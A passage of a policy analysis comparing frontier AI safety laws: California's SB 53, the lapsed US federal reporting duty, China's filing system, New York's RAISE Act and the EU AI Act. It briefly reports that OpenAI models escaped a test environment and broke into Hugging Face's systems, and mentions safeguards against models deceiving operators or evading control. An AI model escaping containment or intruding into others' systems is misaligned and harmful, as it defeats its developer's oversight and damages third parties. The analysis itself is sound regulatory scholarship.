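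Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
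| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following the framework |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers (last row).

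The California Chamber of Commerce and two tech industry groups argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. The objection is fair, because a company with $400 million in revenue could train the most dangerous model in the world without having to write a safety plan. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models also applies to SB 53, which has the same computation threshold. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies for now and might need another law later.

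### What developers must publish

A frontier AI framework is the developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

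The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures the model's weights against theft and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

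The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The statute lets them do this in a system card, so companies that already published one could keep the format.

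A summary can leave out much of what a reader would need. For example, the statute does not explicitly require a developer to report how many times its model attempted a test it failed. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

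### Models used only inside the company

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, companies submit them through the same confidential portal as incident reports. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

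Under SB 53, the quarterly summaries of internal model assessments are the only regular way for officials to learn about unreleased models, and they could be valuable. But the law requires a summary of "any" assessment the developer's own plan produces, so a company that seldom assesses its internal models will have little to summarize. A model could also be in heavy internal use for most of a quarter before the Office of Emergency Services heard about it.

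### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

The unravelling argument assumes that a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. SB 53 partly makes this true by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that ran twelve tests and described only the nine reassuring ones could violate the law. Honestly reporting a badly designed test probably would not, because the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

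The company's own staff are the people most likely to know about the three missing tests. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't mention journalists. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act.

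An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to each person who files one, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

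The narrow definition of a covered employee leaves out an engineer on another team who comes across a hidden result, as well as the contractors who often do the testing. The engineer still has some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of any law. The working group had noticed that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not break any law, so the general law might not protect an employee who reported it. SB 53 partly addresses this by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its framework.

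Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company liable for it. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first offense that caused harm or an imminent threat, a cap of at least $10 million for any model it covered. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might count as many and cost much more than $1 million. Publicity and the risk of losing government contracts may worry a large developer more than the fine.

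### The first year

The law did not lead to many new documents. Anthropic had told legislators that it and many other developers already published safety policies and system cards, and that SB 53 would make this a legal duty. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are.

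*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public allegation of non-compliance, which concerned the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their operators or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

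OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the world rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

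The statute's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not the duty to comply with a framework. If the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework correctly, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely read it another way. But a court would first have to decide the meaning of a framework that OpenAI itself wrote.

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The company had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed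 it. One Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Whatever the motive, the proposal deserves a hearing because it would apply the law at the stage when outsiders know least about a model.

Legislators passed two bills on auditing, but no amendment, before their session ended on 31 August. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom called the certification framework the first in the nation, but *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, as Moses points out in *California State Politics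 AI Safety Overview* (2026). A company audited under SB 813 can use the audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking officials to study stronger measures. One was placing auditors inside large developers' laboratories, much as Bengio and his co-authors had proposed in 2024. Others were independent verification of frameworks and transparency reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

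The officials' recommendations, released in November, call for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Most of these measures would need new legislation. Hadfield, who signed the 2023 proposals, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

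The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* the same month, with contributors from GovAI. The paper is more favorable to the existing law. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It says California still needs better evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework should be. One contributor, Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 working group and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

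### A plan without a standard

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it, but doesn't require the plan to be good. Before the final vote, the Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

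The lack of a standard also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until it has failed 300 independent attempts to break into a test network, while a rival promises to test "as appropriate". The first developer breaks the law if it releases its model after 280 attempts, even if all of them failed. The rival could run only ten and would probably comply, although it would know far less about its model. A lawyer for the first company would advise it to make fewer specific promises next year. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company's framework tied particular safeguards to a particular rating.

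Developers can also weaken a plan that has become inconvenient. On a plain reading of the statute, a company could drop the 300-attempt rule one day, release the model the next, and publish the change with a justification up to 30 days later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than having a voluntary plan and being honest about it, and allows changes as needed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had already weakened key safety commitments.

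Supporters reply that published commitments are worth more when they are backed by law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can monitor and enforce, and to gather the information that later policy will need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislative standard for cybersecurity tests written in 2025 might well have been out of date by the summer of 2026.

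The claim about enforcement is correct. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety policy risked embarrassment, and now it also risks a lawsuit. Critics can also examine the justification a company must publish for every material change to its policy. But these measures work best for companies that have already made specific promises, and the law gives those companies little reason to make more.

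The evidence has been slow to arrive. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must produce annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers starting in January 2027, but both will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may not learn which developer had the problem. Officials may have learned a good deal in confidence during 2026, but the public debate that year shifted in response to the disclosure of break-ins that SB 53 did not require anyone to report. Recommending that the state set its own baseline standards largely concedes the critics' point, although legislators in 2025 had much less evidence to justify such standards.

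### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. SB 53 requires companies to write about the dangers of their own products, a subject on which experts disagree, so a developer could challenge it as compelled speech. The business groups that criticized the bill in September 2025 focused on trade secrets, deadlines and penalties. But that December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, as part of a wider effort to override state rules.

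Courts review some compelled disclosures more leniently than others. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made some anti-abortion pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

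Two later decisions, both issued in 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made large social media companies report to the state on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that these reports went beyond ordinary commercial disclosure because companies had to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, and California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

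*NetChoice v. Bonta* involved a children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment too, because it made companies give opinions about harm and act as censors for the state. WilmerHale reports that California repealed and replaced the law in September 2026.

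A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also an opinion about harm, written to a definition supplied by the state. These assessments are the most vulnerable part of SB 53, especially because AI testing is weak, which makes "a 1% chance of a serious accident" hard to call purely factual. But the state has good answers. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a product, which are much further from political debate than hate speech is. Developers choose their own thresholds and wording. A model's release date and supported languages are plainly factual, and reports that go only to an agency resemble the accident reports that companies in other industries have filed for decades.

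The law's lack of standards helps it in court, because a developer that can write almost any plan will find it harder to argue that the state is compelling its speech. A stricter law wouldn't necessarily be more vulnerable. Requiring a company to run a certain test or be able to shut its model down regulates conduct rather than speech. If the company also had to report how many times its model broke into a test network, that number would be closer to a plain fact than a general judgment about catastrophe is.

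## Registration in Washington, Beijing and New York

California's SB 53 does not require developers to register, so the state learns that a company has a frontier model when the company publishes or reports something about it. Three other governments have tried to find out more directly. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US federal government required developers to report on models they were training or planning to train. China has required many providers of generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, to file with its internet regulator since 2023. New York requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027.

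| | United States, 2023–2025 | China | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| When | From the planning stage | Before public release | Before developing, releasing or operating a model in the state; renewal every two years |
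| With whom | Commerce Department | Internet regulator, through its local offices | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Facts given | Training plans, security, test results, location and size of clusters | Safety assessment, test questions, information on training data | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| Who sees them | Federal officials | Officials; the public sees a list of services | Officials; the public sees a list of companies |
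| Powers over the developer | Demand information | Refuse a filing, inspect, suspend a service | Fine a company that fails to file, add reporting rules |

### The federal reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use" foundation model (Federal Register, 2023). The order used this term for a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, name whoever owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attackers.

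The companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. A company that had run no tests had no results to report, as with SB 53's quarterly summaries.

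A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, whether or not they developed AI themselves. They had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was a set of machines in one data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running flat out, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in under two weeks:

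10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

Officials could compare the two lists and, if a company reported a cluster of this size but no model, ask why. The check was imperfect because a cluster half as large could train the same model in about two months, and its owner wouldn't have had to report it.

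The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American companies that rent out computing power. The companies would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, and to identify that customer. Such reports are useful evidence because they don't come from the developer, who may have reasons to stay quiet.

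Biden based the developers' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Willfully refusing can mean a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act allowed Biden to proceed without Congress. But it is mainly about supplies, so the order had to present safety reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A developer could have argued that a chatbot's test results had little to do with supply, but no court had to decide the question before the duty ended.

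The order required information "on an ongoing basis" but set no schedule. In September 2024, after a pilot survey of companies, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Companies would have had to include training runs and cluster purchases planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's follow-up questions. The proposal also raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

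The department never finished the rule. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. It was created and ended quickly because a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could restore the duty just as quickly.

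On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for judging which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. An earlier outline had a 90-day period.

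Officials who take part can try the model themselves, which Biden's order did not provide for. But participation is voluntary, so they may not hear about a model whose developer prefers to keep it private, and the federal government has no list of the models it hasn't seen.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Providers must file through their local cyberspace office if a service has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) translates the phrase. The phrase is broad enough to cover most public chatbots, and the filing requirement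 does not depend on how much computation went into the model.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the national regulator for its algorithm and another with the provincial regulator for its generative AI component. The provincial filing is the one that involves extensive safety testing.

Before release, the provider assesses its own service and submits the results along with its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for the assessment, which became a national standard the following year. The requirements list 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The provider must write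 at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31.

It then draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test also uses two other sets of at least 500 questions each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set. The other set contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. This limit stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

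These requirements are more specific than anything in SB 53, which lets the developer choose the tests and the passing score. But the 31 risks mostly cover what a model says to the public. They have little to do with the catastrophic risks that concern American legislators, such as whether a model can help make a pathogen, break into a network or escape its developer's control. A provider could follow the requirements closely and learn almost nothing about those risks.

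The register is growing quickly. The regulator had 64 services on file in December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. By the end of 2025 there were 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that call on a model already on file instead of using their own.

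The regulator publishes the names of the services on this register. The list described in CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) included DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. An application that is already online should also display the name of the model it uses and the filing number, either in a prominent place or on its product page. Neither the list nor the label shows how the model did on its 2,000 questions.

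The Chinese regulator has more power over AI services than American authorities have under either of the other two schemes. It can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications, it took action against more than 14,000 products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of products on the two lists combined, but the figure covers all kinds of violation and doesn't show how many products had failed to file.

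### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which is very different from the original, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

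The original text prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as PYMNTS reported. It also required them to send their safety protocols to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The amendments removed both provisions, of which the ban was the most important loss, and replaced much of the text with California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation would originally have cost up to $10 million, and later ones up to $30 million each.

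The amendments also changed which companies face the strictest duties. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computation. The final law instead uses California's revenue test, which leaves the same gap in both states. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could stay off New York's register unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue.

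Unlike California, New York has a register of large frontier developers. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The developer must give its business names, its main address, the address of each New York office and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, which few owners will reach.

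A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. The last condition is odd because the statutory list of required contents does not include the name of a model. The office will publish the names of companies that have filed. It must leave out their contact details, but the section does not make ownership information confidential.

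The act requires the Department of Financial Services to divide the office's operating costs among registered developers in "pro rata shares" but doesn't say whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. This funding protects the office from some budget cuts, but its income depends on finding the companies that should pay.

A developer that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any costs it owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than even the smallest company on the register earns in seven hours. The Attorney General's penalties are larger, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to large developers that fail to submit a required document or report an incident, make misleading statements about risk, or ignore their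 own frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, counts the disclosure statement among the required documents, so refusing to register could cost much more than $1,000 a day.

The office's power to make rules may matter more than the statement. The act lets the office decide what other information the statement must contain and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include reporting what happened after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could therefore bring back something close to the original bill's duty to submit safety protocols. It could probably also ask for a list of models in training, with the computation used for each. It could not easily bring back the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because that ban limits conduct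 and the office's power concerns information.

New York also requires a developer to get the office's agreement to submit its summaries of risk from internal use on a schedule other than quarterly, while California only requires it to notify the state.

New York's AI oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still very small. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE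 Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way.

This is enough staff to keep a list of companies, and the state may need little more by January. It is unlikely to be enough to read technical risk assessments critically or to investigate incident reports once the law's 72-hour reporting deadline applies.

### A company, a service or a model in training

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors called for developers to register key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout the systems' life cycle. How close each scheme comes to this proposal depends mostly on what it registers. Suppose a company plans a model in January, trains it from March to August, gives it to its own engineers in September and releases it as a chatbot the following January.

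Under Biden's order and the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed, officials would have heard about the model around the time training began. In China, the regulator would first see it when the company prepared to release the chatbot, probably in the autumn. A filing in Beijing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), now that the city gives companies one-on-one guidance. New York would have the company's name all along, but the basic disclosure statement would not mention the model. The office might first read about it in a summary of internal risk assessments in December, if the company had assessed it by then.

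These months matter because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model. A register of services would not have included that model, and a register of companies would have listed only OpenAI itself. Under Biden's order, the government would have known about the model if its training had passed the threshold, though registering it would not have stopped the break-in.

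The American order thus came closest to the 2024 proposal in its timing. Of the rules now in force, the European Union's duty to notify regulators of individual models comes nearest. Bengio and his co-authors also wanted developers to describe their data sets, but the order explicitly required reports only on training, weights and tests. Data affected only the reporting threshold, which fell to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. China's regulator learns more about training data, but only late and for public services, while New York's statement doesn't cover data.

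A life-cycle register also has to track changes after launch. According to China's notice, only one service changed its filing information in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 were already on file. Developers retrain and adjust their models far more often than that, so either these changes rarely affect the information on file or providers aren't updating it. Either way, the register mainly records what a service was like when it launched.

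New York's list provides the least information about models and won't show how many frontier models a company has, but it still has uses. Officials who learn of a dangerous flaw at night will have three people to call. Ownership records can help them work out which companies are affiliates, and so whether a group passes the revenue test. Because the list is public, a journalist can also see that a well-known developer is missing and ask why, which is a small step towards letting outsiders hold a company's silence against it.

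### Thresholds that age

A computation threshold that identifies the most capable models today may not do so in three years. If training methods keep improving at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Bengio and his co-authors estimated, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 2.5^3, or about 6.4 × 10^24, three years later. A model as capable as those Biden's order was written for would then need only about a sixteenth of the computation. As companies spend more on training, models that are no longer near the frontier will also exceed 10^26 operations.

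The order handled this well by telling the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, and the department's change to the networking speed was an early example. New York wrote its threshold into the statute. DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual reports, which start in January 2028, but its power to carry out the act probably doesn't let it rewrite the definitions. Registering companies instead of models makes updating the threshold less urgent, since a company with one model above it stays on the list even if its newer models fall below, but this doesn't help with a company whose only dangerous model is below the threshold.

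China's register has no compute threshold, so it won't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But it has 1,245 entries, and the public has no obvious way to tell which few are at the frontier.

Another reply is that setting the threshold for registration too low does little harm. Unnecessary registration means some paperwork for a company, whereas unnecessary licensing may delay harmless products. This argument holds for New York's disclosure statement, which requires facts that any company already has. It is weaker for the charge for the office's operating costs, because half a million dollars a year would be a serious burden for a small developer. A state that wanted to register more companies could fix this by charging in proportion to revenue.

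### Trade secrets

The details that make a register useful to officials also make it worth stealing. Reports under Biden's order could reveal what a company planned to train, where its computers were and how it protected its weights, all of which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Governments do lose sensitive records. In 2015, the United States disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office.

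New York's register contains little commercially sensitive information. Competitors already know the addresses of large AI companies, and although private owners may value their privacy, their names wouldn't help a competitor build a model. The summaries of internal risk assessments are more sensitive. The act protects them much as California's does, by exempting them from public records requests and limiting which officials can read them. It also copies California's rules on redacting published documents.

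When reports are confidential, fewer people can notice that something is wrong. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This wouldn't require a new statute, because the act allows DIGIT to pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies. A state with one AI specialist could then benefit from another state's staff. But each additional office with access would increase the risk of a leak.

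It therefore makes sense to sort the information by how much harm a leak would do. A company's name, a model's existence and the rough amount of computation it used could go to many officials without much danger, and the first two could often be public. The exact location of a cluster and the defenses around a model's weights should stay with the few people who need them. A leak would justify moving such details out of a register, but not leaving out a model's existence.

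### From registration to licensing

Some opponents fear that registration will turn into licensing. A company that registers can go ahead once it has given the authority its information, but a company that needs a license has to wait for permission, which the authority can refuse.

China's system is the best evidence for the fear that registration becomes licensing, but it has worked like licensing almost from the start, so it doesn't show that a simple register tends to become a licensing system. Although it is officially a filing, the regulator examines the safety assessment before accepting it, and a provider without a filing number cannot lawfully launch a service that needs one. For the company, waiting two months for a number is very much like waiting two months for a license.

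New York offers some evidence of gradual growth. Its law is worded like a licensing rule, since it forbids large developers to operate without a current statement. Yet the act gives DIGIT no grounds to refuse a complete statement from a company it considers dangerous, and the daily penalty does not shut down a model. Supporters of stricter rules are already discussing the next step. In November 2026, before the first law had taken effect, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) described a proposed second version that would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and might limit the computing power that companies use.

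A legislature can guard against this by writing the limit into law. Trump's June 2026 order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A registration law could include the same prohibition. This would reassure companies, although a later legislature could remove it.

A government can stop a model it already knows about without a register, as the federal order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that same month. Officials knew about both models because Anthropic had released one and was offering the other to selected customers. A register would matter more for a model unknown outside the company developing it.

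Bengio, Hinton, Yao and their co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, so they would not object to registration on the grounds that it could lead to licensing. Opponents of licensing have more reason to worry, since registration would make licensing easier by identifying the companies to license. But New York would still have to pass another law, and most of the companies it would license are already well known.

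## The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If a model poses what the act calls "systemic risk", the company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must also test the model, limit the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies send most of this information to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, and have to publish less of it than California requires.

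### Which models pose systemic risk

The strict rules apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The 400-billion-parameter model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% short of California's threshold but far above the EU's. The version that uses only 40 billion parameters at a time takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train, 4% short of the EU's threshold.

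The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. There is no revenue test, so a lack of sales does not exempt a start-up with a dangerous model from these rules, though it could exempt the start-up from New York's register. Before the Commission can designate a model, it has to find out that the model exists and what it can do.

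The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. Training one cost tens of millions of euros at the time. As with the American thresholds, more companies will cross it as training gets cheaper, including some far from the frontier.

The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 and marks no amendments. Other parts of the act did change that year. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the "AI Omnibus" postponed the rules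 for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model developers.

### Notifying the Commission

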